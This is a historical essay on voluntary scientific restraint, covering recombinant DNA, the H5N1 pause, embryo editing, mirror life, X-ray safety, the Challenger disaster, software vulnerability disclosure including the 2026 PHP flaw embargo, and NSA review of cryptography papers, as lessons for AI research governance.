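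Commercial pressure has grown since 1975, however. Only a few participants at Asilomar came from companies, and Genentech did not yet exist. The astronomer Martin Rees argued in 2003 that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach than in 1975, because the scientific community was larger and competition more intense. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. When AI researchers used the same venue in 2017 for the meeting that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, companies already employed many of the field's leaders.

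In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the conference's 50th anniversary. They included ethicists, social scientists and security experts as well as biologists, and they discussed a much broader agenda than in 1975, including biological weapons and AI. Groups of participants drafted separate appeals, which they called "entreaties", for individuals to sign, but the participants did not agree on a common set of rules.

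## Voluntary limits in biology since 2011

Biologists seldom stop their own research. When influenza researchers announced a pause in January 2012, *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) identified only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s. Researchers have since tried to stop one another from making babies from edited embryos and building organisms from mirror-image molecules. The flu researchers apparently kept to their pause until they ended it themselves. One scientist defied the norm against making babies from edited embryos, and dozens of people knew or suspected it at the time. Nobody is known to be building a mirror organism.

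### The pause on H5N1 experiments

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread from person to person. That year, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo each produced mutant H5N1 viruses that spread readily among ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both researchers wanted to learn how a pandemic strain might arise. Critics feared that a virus would escape or that someone would copy the experiments.

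The first formal objection came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government. In December 2011, on its recommendation, the government asked *Science* and *Nature* to delete key details from the two papers. The researchers "reluctantly agreed", according to Canadian Poultry's *Scientists Behind Lab Bred Bird Flu Suspend Research For 60 Days*, provided that the government set up a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. But in March 2012, the board reviewed revised manuscripts and supported publishing both, unanimously in Kawaoka's case and by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

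In a separate step, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in a letter published in both journals on 20 January 2012. During the pause, they would not make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the transmissible ones they already had. The NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said they would also abide by it. Few laboratories did such work, and no breach seems to have come to light.

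CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) shows that the researchers had strong reasons to volunteer. Paul Keim, the chair of the biosecurity board, had promoted the idea along with Fouchier and Kawaoka. Fouchier acknowledged that he and the other initiators worried that a government might stop the research, and called it "a pity that it has come to this". The NIH had also paid for both studies. In 1974, biologists stopped before any legislator took an interest, whereas the flu researchers stopped a month after the government intervened. In their letter, they assured the public that the experiments had been safe and promised to explain the benefits, so they seem to have wanted the time more to win an argument than to reconsider.

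Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, praised the pause but doubted that anyone could produce an international plan in 60 days. The researchers extended it, but by October its leaders wanted it to end. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that scientists with approval from their governments and institutions should resume work. Governments had not agreed on how dangerous the viruses were. Dutch advisers accepted the enhanced level 3 laboratory that Fouchier already used, while Canada required level 4, the highest grade of containment, as Fouchier and colleagues noted.

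In January 2013, the researchers declared the pause over, explaining in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The pause continued in the United States and for American-funded research abroad, because the US government had not yet decided its conditions for the work. The profession was now deferring to governments and had not agreed on a limit of its own to replace the pause.

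### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

Scientists still disagreed about the experiments in the summer of 2014. After accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at federal laboratories, one group called for curbs on creating potential pandemic viruses, and another replied that existing safeguards were adequate. The two statements showed that virologists and their public health colleagues had no shared norm to uphold.

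That October, the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to pause such work voluntarily. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects individually before paying for them. A broader oversight policy followed in 2024.

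In May 2025, an executive order called for tougher restrictions within months. Reason (2025), an American magazine, reported that the deadlines passed without a new policy and that the NIH still appeared to be funding risky virus research, although the agency had suspended some projects in June 2025. The White House approved a replacement policy in July 2026. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office, the new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a biological agent or toxin more harmful, with serious consequences for society.

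The ban described in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) covers research that seeks any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or helping it resist drugs, or that carries a substantial risk of producing one. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Scientists and their institutions must now attest that a project falls outside the definition, and a single independent board will review work for all federal agencies. Agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to publish guidance. Until they finish, projects that the NIH flagged in June 2025 remain suspended.

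Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Fouchier and Kawaoka had defended their work on the same grounds in 2012. The voluntary pause gave everyone a year to talk but apparently changed few minds about which experiments were worth doing. Every lasting restriction since then has depended on who funds the research.

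### The 2015 calls for restraint on embryo editing

Editing the DNA of an embryo, an egg or a sperm cell can change every cell of the resulting child, including the cells that pass DNA to later generations. Biologists call this heritable or germline editing. It became much easier after 2012, when Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, helped turn a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place.

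Doudna organised a small meeting in Napa, California, in January 2015, and invited two veterans of Asilomar, Paul Berg and David Baltimore. In March, the participants published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged anyone from trying to create an edited baby while discussion continued. Another group's article in *Nature* called for scientists to stop editing human reproductive cells even for laboratory research. An international summit that December took a position closer to Doudna's, accepting laboratory research but calling it irresponsible to start a pregnancy until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. *Scientific American* describes the result as an informal moratorium.

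In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies softened the earlier wording on heritable genome editing. It concluded that clinical trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague", and it did not ask for an international ban.

### What He Jiankui's colleagues knew

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, China, spoke at another of Doudna's meetings in January 2017. He Jiankui said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible", but five weeks later he applied to a hospital ethics committee for permission to create them. He planned to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. The fathers had HIV, but a routine laboratory procedure already prevented them from passing it to their children, so the babies had little to gain. Eight couples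 enrolled. Edited twin girls were born in October 2018, and the news broke in late November, just before a second summit, held in Hong Kong.

*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reported that Ryan Ferrell, a publicist hired by He Jiankui, listed about 60 people outside the project who had known about it or suspected it. Ferrell had an interest in showing that his client was not a lone rogue, and "suspected" is a broad term. But several of those people have confirmed what they knew, and some of their emails survive.

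Stephen Quake of Stanford University, who had supervised He Jiankui, said he advised him against the experiment and, when that had no effect, urged him to get proper ethical approval. On hearing of the pregnancy in April 2018, Quake wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, responded to the same news by writing that the experiment was risking the child's health and that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Mello still remained an adviser to the company, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese scientist told U.S. Nobelist about gene-edited babies*. Another adviser, Bill Efcavitch, privately hoped that the pregnancy would fail.

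The fiercest objection on record came from Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the 2017 report. Porteus recalled spending 30 to 45 minutes in January 2018 telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong, then assuming that he had dissuaded him. By then the team had already tried once to start a pregnancy and failed. Colleagues heard about the successful pregnancy about three months later, so a warning to the Chinese authorities in January might have come in time.

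Porteus and Quake gave these accounts after the scandal, when they had reason to stress how firmly they had objected. The emails are better evidence, and show both disapproval and courtesy. Stanford investigated Quake, Porteus and the bioethicist William Hurlbut, who had also tried to dissuade He Jiankui, and cleared all three without publishing its findings. Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's doctoral supervisor, attended a meeting where couples discussed consent. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams notes a 2022 report that Deem regularly received data from the trial. Deem, who has left Rice, denies this.

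### Why private disapproval was not enough

Robert Pollack had also objected privately to Berg's experiment in 1971, and Berg gave way. He Jiankui heard similar criticism and went ahead, so the objectors needed some way to impose consequences, but they had little leverage. Mello kept his position at the company, Quake sent congratulations, and nobody warned He Jiankui that they would contact his university if he continued.

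The objectors could not easily combine their efforts either, because few of them knew who else had been told. In Cristina Bicchieri's terms, scattered private conversations gave He Jiankui only a weak normative expectation and little reason to fear punishment. They also let each confidant assume that the matter was being dealt with. Some confidants did not think He would go through with it, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018).

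Scientists also expect one another to keep unpublished work confidential. A scientist who broke that confidence would have risked losing a friend and perhaps making a false accusation, and had no duty to report and no obvious office to call. He Jiankui told Porteus that an ethics panel had approved the study, although the hospital later said it suspected the signatures were forged. Yu Jun, a Chinese geneticist who sat in on the consent meeting, said that what was happening in the room "was not my business".

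A second explanation is that the norm itself was at fault. Benjamin Hurlbut, William Hurlbut's son and a critic of the Asilomar model, argues that scientific leaders failed to set a clear enough limit and that the 2017 report helped encourage the experiment. He Jiankui did tell the summit's organisers that he had complied with all the criteria. Richard Hynes, who helped write the report, answers that He Jiankui ignored the criteria, and Alta Charo, another co-author, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. Charo may be right, but a clear prohibition would have been more useful to his confidants, who could then have reported a violation without first deciding whether vague criteria applied.

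### The response, and the companies that followed

Scientists quickly condemned the experiment once it became public. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling it "crazy", and Baltimore, who co-chaired the Hong Kong summit, described it as a failure of self-regulation. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. A third edited child had been born by then. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

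Researchers still disagreed about what should replace the informal moratorium. The Hong Kong organisers declined to call for a ban, while a group of prominent scientists called for a fixed-term moratorium in *Nature* in March 2019. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee proposed a confidential way to report unsafe or illegal editing. This addressed the confidants' problem more directly by giving them a way to report what they knew, though it would not oblige anyone to do so.

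No other scientist is known to have produced an edited baby since, but the threat of prison makes it hard to credit the profession's norm alone. The U.S. Congress has also barred the Food and Drug Administration since the end of 2015 from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, under a clause it must renew every year.

Companies began testing this restraint in 2025. Lucas Harrington, a biotechnology investor, told the public radio station WYSU (2025) that his firm was considering building a company to edit embryos "safely and responsibly". He later co-founded Preventive. A reporter interviewed by KQED had found that its backers included the family office of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said that Preventive's executives had privately spoken of a couple interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate and said that the company would do enough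 preclinical research before any birth.

By April 2026, at least three start-ups had shown interest in editing embryos for pregnancies (Undark, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026). One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. In September, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin was testing its methods on cells and hoped to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

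The medical market for embryo editing may be very small. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that, for 19 disorders, fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents without this option. Max Berry, a co-founder of another biotechnology company, told a 2025 meeting near Berkeley that editing was therefore useful only for enhancement, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. A company that needs many customers has a reason to go beyond the rare diseases for which scientists find editing easiest to defend.

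Funders also have less power over embryo editing than the NIH had over recombinant DNA research. The US government does not fund studies on human embryos, so the money comes from private sources. Zimmer (2026) reported in June that the embryo-testing company Nucleus Genomics will support the next stage of embryo-editing research by Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University. Egli's team has not tried to start a pregnancy. Patents still provide one check, because the Broad Institute licenses some of the most precise editing tools and forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes.

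### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one. Its proteins are built from left-handed components, and its DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop such an organism if it escaped.

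Scientists noticed this danger early but did not act. In 1992, after chemists made the first mirror-image protein, a letter in *Science* warned that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life and that "the synthesisers of life" should think about this before starting, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* recounts. The idea seemed too remote to worry about. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, remembers that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there. The foundation then awarded two grants together worth nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

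The alarm that did spread began at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that the organisation funded Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, who grew worried and in February 2022 explained why to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists to find the flaw in the argument, and none could. A larger group then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

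Some of the people the organisers persuaded had a stake in the research. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared one of the 2019 grants. Glass realised that much of his last 20 years' work on synthetic cells might help to cause a catastrophe. Both co-wrote *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a 38-author paper that *Science* published in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. The organisers cultivated this norm of caution by inviting experts to prove them wrong. Experts who have tried and failed to refute an argument are probably more committed to it than people who have only signed a letter.

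There was very little research on making mirror organisms to halt. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reported in July that no group was known to be trying to make one. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies say they will not fund research leading to a mirror organism, and UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and accessible to more people.

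The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened a Mirror Life Policy Working Group, with members from several Chinese institutions, to recommend where governments should set limits. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* also favours working with China, and argues that secrecy would be impractical and destabilising because the materials and skills are available worldwide. In November 2026, RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which estimates that mirror life could be created in 10 to 30 years.

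These endorsements are less independent than they look, because one determined group did much to put the warning on so many agendas. Some of the scientists who wrote the paper founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving and Sloan help to finance. The fund provides Carnegie's secretariat and asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject in September 2025. The scientists had also briefed the United Nations before publishing. These ties don't make the warning wrong, but they do mean the endorsements should not be counted as separate judgments.

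### Why restraint came easily

Researchers had the advantage of acting early. Nobody can yet build even an ordinary cell from scratch, let alone a mirror one, so they could renounce the goal without abandoning experiments that were about to succeed. Few groups have the skills to attempt it, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. Little money was at stake either, since the two American grants were small compared with the investment in gene editing and no company was selling a product that needed a living mirror cell.

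The benefits were also easy to separate from the danger. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company working on mirror proteins and co-wrote the warning, points out that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Drug developers like the molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, and can keep making them chemically without a living mirror cell. The flu researchers, by contrast, considered the dangerous viruses essential to what they wanted to learn.

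In the two-laboratory game, going ahead alone offered very little reward, so a laboratory hardly needed to trust its rivals in order to hold back. Mirror life is therefore also weak evidence of what scientists will do when restraint requires a large sacrifice. The decision by Adamala and Glass to give up a project they had been excited about is some evidence, but most of those who endorse the norm have given up nothing.

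Researchers find it harder to agree on limits that would mean giving up more. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could manufacture mirror drugs efficiently. Adamala would draw the line at the mirror ribosome because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks a mirror ribosome is still far from a mirror organism and that the medical benefits justify the work. Oehm argues for stopping well short of the final danger, because if the line were just before it, even a small breach could be disastrous.

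### Researchers who doubt the warning

Zhu thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. The biochemist David Perrin, of the University of British Columbia, thinks there is only weak evidence that immune systems would miss mirror bacteria, since short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work against them, and thinks drug-resistant germs are a greater threat.

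Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that a mirror bacterium would compete poorly with natural ones. He later ranked mirror bacteria at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Yet he also suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, according to the proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Another participant, Romy Chakraborty, thought it too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. The proceedings record a wide range of views and a lack of significant evidence about the threat.

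The critics have a good point about evidence, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. Researchers can still study how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for this work. Reassuring results may weaken restraint, while alarming ones may lead more researchers to accept a limit at the ribosome. Glass worries about what will happen once the technical obstacles have fallen. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he said he could imagine a drug company promising to keep its mirror organisms safely contained and asking everyone to trust it.

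## Fields where caution followed injuries and attacks, and how the historical cases compare

The physicists of 1940 and the biologists of 1974 took precautions before their research had injured anyone, but other professions became careful only after accidents. Steven Pinker and Rohin Shah expect AI researchers to learn largely by noticing and correcting failures, so it matters how long other professions took to learn and who was harmed in the meantime.

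### X-ray injuries and the protection committees

Wilhelm Röntgen announced the discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, and doctors were soon using them to look at broken bones. Injuries followed in 1896. A history published by the European Environment Agency lists Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla among those who noticed damage to eyes or skin. Most people still believed X-rays were harmless if used sensibly, partly because nobody can see or feel them. Some early users blamed their burns on electrical discharges from the equipment, and the cancers took years to appear. In 1901, the Boston dentist William Rollins showed that X-rays could kill guinea pigs and recommended shielding, but few colleagues took his advice.

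Patients could already sue. *The great Galway x rays case 1904* describes the first Irish negligence trial over the medical use of X-rays, which opened in Dublin in February 1904. But such lawsuits mainly encouraged doctors to protect patients, while operators had the highest exposure.

Professional societies eventually began to address operators' safety. The German Roentgen Society issued guidelines in 1913, citing the deaths of radiologists, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996). British recommendations followed in 1915. In March 1921, the London radiologist Ironside Bruce, who had written an influential guide to taking X-ray pictures, died of a blood disease that colleagues attributed to radiation. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Ironside Bruce and the sacrifices made by the early x-ray martyrs*, the shock of his death led to the British X-ray and Radium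 Protection Committee, the first organisation of its kind.

The committee first met on 18 May 1921. A notice published ten days later, *X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee* (1921), lists six bodies that had nominated members, including the Roentgen Society and the National Physical Laboratory. The committee planned to publish advice, collect data and carry out research if necessary, but it had no power to compel anyone. Its first recommendations, issued that July, included a working day of no more than seven hours and a month's holiday a year. In 1928, an international congress of radiologists in Stockholm set up an international committee, which adopted rules based largely on the British ones.

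Radiologists therefore took 25 years after the first injuries to set up a standing committee, and another seven to extend it across borders, even though the victims were their own colleagues. *Early X-ray workers* draws on a German "book of honour" with biographies of 404 people who died from their work with X-rays. The book's title suggests one reason for the delay. If colleagues admire a burned hand as a sacrifice for science, they are less likely to disapprove of the person who took no precautions.

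The societies eventually cultivated a norm of caution without knowing how large the danger was. Doll (1995) explains in *Hazards of ionising radiation* that nobody began to quantify the risks in humans until about half a century after Röntgen's discovery. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that were unsure where the danger started usually failed to cooperate. Radiologists had the same uncertainty, but some of their colleagues had died, and each radiologist benefited from standing behind a lead screen, whatever the others did.

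### A death in a university laboratory

Chemists have known for generations that some of their materials burn or explode. On 29 December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was drawing a liquid that ignites in air into a plastic syringe. The plunger came out, and the liquid set fire to her clothes. She was not wearing a laboratory coat, and she died 18 days later. About two months before the fire, university safety inspectors had noted that people in the laboratory were working without protective coats.

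California's workplace safety agency fined the university about $32,000. In December 2011, Los Angeles prosecutors brought felony charges against the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the chemistry professor who ran the laboratory. This was apparently the first time an American professor was prosecuted over a fatal laboratory accident. The board settled in 2012 by accepting a programme of safety measures and endowing a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. In 2014, Harran agreed to do 800 hours of community service and pay $10,000 to a burn centre, without admitting guilt, and a judge later dismissed the charges.

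The same year, the US National Research Council published *Safe Science*, a report on the safety culture of academic chemistry. It found that universities had concentrated on complying with regulations, which had not produced a strong safety culture. Professors run their groups largely independently, and students, who do most of the experiments, soon leave. The council recommended that universities consider professors' safety records when deciding promotions and pay, and let staff report near misses without fear of punishment.

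There had been many warnings before Sangji's death. In 2011, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, said it had gathered information on 120 fires, explosions and releases at university and other research laboratories since 2001. In an international survey of about 2,400 scientists, reported in *Nature* in 2013, 86 percent considered their laboratories safe, although nearly half had been injured at work.

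Repeated injuries to a field's workers evidently don't guarantee a norm of caution. In chemistry, unlike radiology, the person at the bench is usually a student or an assistant, while the professor who sets the pace works in an office. Rules on protective clothing already existed, but colleagues did not disapprove enough of people who ignored them. University administrators paid closer attention only after a criminal case, and a threat of prosecution may produce paperwork more readily than it changes what chemists approve and disapprove of.

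### How a careful organisation comes to accept danger

Unsafe habits can also develop in organisations that take safety seriously. People may see something depart from what they originally considered safe and, when nothing terrible happens, gradually come to treat the departure as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

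The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets assumed that hot gas would never damage the rubber rings sealing the joints. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it did. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety and a backup ring, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The rings were damaged again on later flights. Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, so engineers came to expect damage that would have alarmed the designers. The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice.

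Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although investigators had blamed pressure to keep to the launch schedule and many readers concluded that managers had knowingly broken the rules. Her finding makes the case more worrying, because more reviews of the same kind would not have helped. She may understate how visible the danger was, since Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the manufacturer, had warned in writing six months before the accident that the joint could cause a catastrophe. But the process was evidently not limited to one set of managers. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after years of accepting that pieces of insulating foam broke off and struck the craft.

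In Galan and Izquierdo's simulations, norms decayed because offences were so rare that agents lost the habit of punishing them. Vaughan describes norms decaying for the opposite reason, that departures are frequent and appear harmless. A profession that relies on small failures as warnings, as Shah hopes AI researchers will, has to heed even those that cause no damage.

### When to publish a software flaw

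Computer security has faced attacks almost continuously since the late 1980s. Its best-known norm of caution is about when to disclose a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system. The person who finds one can tell only the company that makes the software or tell everybody.

On 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, spread through several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Administrators struggled to share information about how to stop it. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency funded a coordination centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of flaws and pass them to the companies responsible.

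In its early years, CERT generally published nothing about a flaw until a fix was ready. Critics complained that companies had little reason to hurry if nobody else knew about the flaw, and that attackers might already know. Many of these critics joined Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993 where members posted full details. Companies replied that this gave attackers instructions while most customers were still unprotected. The dispute led to a compromise in which the finder tells the company privately and publishes after a fixed period, whether or not a fix exists. CERT adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000, and Google's security research team, Project Zero, chose 90 days when it started in 2014.

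A deadline gives the software company a reason not to delay, since it will face angry customers if it misses the date. The researcher loses little by waiting, because the credit arrives only a few weeks late. By Google's count, companies had fixed about 96 percent of Project Zero's findings in time by mid-2019. No law required researchers to wait, but CERT, Google and a number of individual researchers wrote explicit policies and argued for them in public, so the norm did not simply emerge from researchers' ordinary dealings.

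### AI-assisted bug finding and the PHP leak

Waiting protects people only while nobody else finds the same flaw. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance each month of finding it independently, the chance that it stays secret for three months is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. If the monthly chance rises to 40 percent, the flaw has only a 60 percent chance of staying secret for one month and about a 22 percent chance for three. These numbers are invented, but in 2026 AI models made independent discovery more likely.

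In September, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a programmer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about and used AI agents to find it before the fix came out. A much larger test came in October with PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70 percent of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) recounts that an audit turned up signs of one serious flaw in 2024. PHP's security team, which works by consensus, could not agree on a repair, and nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that flaw and a related one. OpenAI and two other security companies found the same flaws in their own audits.

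The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, gave the fix in advance to large hosting companies and software distributors. Everyone was supposed to stay silent until Thursday 22 October. According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, news of the flaws leaked in several places on 20 October. Somebody posted a warning on a forum, and screenshots of it spread. Calif released a demonstration video by mistake, and another security firm then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Tom's Hardware reported in *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* that a forum user who had accidentally helped to break the news said they had not known of any restrictions.

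PHP's developers moved the release forward to Wednesday. Early that day, Chainguard, one of the distributors that had received the fix, shipped it to its customers before anyone else could get it. The foundation protested that attackers could now study the fix while other users waited. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of attacks had justified acting early. Barnes (2026) rejected that claim in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Frédéric Joliot had given much the same reason for publishing in 1939, that the secret was already out. That was probably partly true this time, because Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October.

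Observers disagreed about how well the norm had held. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, called the discovery a model of cooperation that broke down at the critical moment. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thought the embargo had largely held and had prevented a wave of break-ins, but added that the flaws were hard to exploit and that everyone had been lucky. Whittaker's view seems closer to the facts, since dozens of people in competing companies kept a valuable secret for ten weeks before it came out two days early. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the profession had overreacted.

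Security researchers are now shortening the time they keep software flaws secret. Project Zero previously gave software companies 90 days to repair a flaw and users another 30 to install the repair. In November, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) abolished the extra 30 days, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its repair almost at once. The 90-day limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero chose gradual cuts after software companies warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unrepaired flaws.

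Three days later, Anthropic cut its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old norms were based on repairs at human speed and a low chance that someone else would find the same flaw. The company also acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws when its existing 90-day deadline passed. Even an organisation that sets its own deadline can find it awkward to enforce it by publishing a flaw, particularly when the software's maintainers are unpaid volunteers.

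### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Cryptographers accepted a norm of caution because a government agency asked for one. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and in the 1970s it lost its near monopoly on cryptography as university researchers began publishing powerful new methods. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes what followed. In 1977, an NSA employee, apparently acting alone, warned a professional engineering society that papers at its symposium might break arms export law. The society held the symposium anyway, though professors presented some of their students' papers so they would have their universities' legal support. The next year, the US patent office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep one of his inventions secret or face up to two years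 in prison. It withdrew the order after protests.

In 1980, the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group of researchers, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary without access to secret information. It proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted, and authors could appeal to a committee or decline. Only Davida dissented, arguing that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one.

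By 1982, about 46 papers had gone through the procedure. The NSA objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. Compliance was easy when the agency wanted almost nothing withheld. The field also had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another and published fewer than 100 papers a year. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau nevertheless saw the agreement as the end of mathematicians' freedom from the kind of control that physicists and biologists already faced.

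The scheme seems never to have been formally ended, and its decline is poorly documented. The most likely explanation is that the conditions Wallerstein listed disappeared. Banks and computer companies needed encryption, so the number of researchers grew, and many of them worked outside the United States and had no reason to consult an American agency. In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle and agreed to the NSA's request not to publish it, but a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Many cryptographers also believed that open research made everyone's communications safer, so colleagues were more likely to admire Gilmore than to shun him. The government relied increasingly on export controls, which were legally binding.

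### The cases side by side

The table compares these fields with the earlier cases from physics and biology. Each entry describes the period when researchers were deciding whether to hold back.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Size of the field | How concrete the hazard was | Harm already done? | Could editors or funders enforce restraint? | Threat of law | Commercial rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
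| Fission, 1939–40 | Refugee physicists | Small, several countries | Theoretical at first | No | Editors, from 1940 | Weak | Slight |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists at meetings | Small, growing | Specific experiments, unproven danger | No | Funders, from 1975 | After the pause began | Just beginning |
| H5N1 flu, 2012 | Government advisers | A few laboratories | Viruses already made | Not from the experiments | Both | Strong | Slight |
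| Embryo editing, 2015–18 | Leading biologists | Large, with cheap tools | Specific procedure | No | Only partly | Varied by country | Slight, growing since |
| Mirror life, 2024 | A grantmaker and scientists | A few groups | Theoretical, likely at least a decade away | No | Funders | Weak | Slight |
| X-rays, 1896–1928 | Radiologists and their societies | Large | Visible injuries | Yes | No | Patients' lawsuits | Slight |
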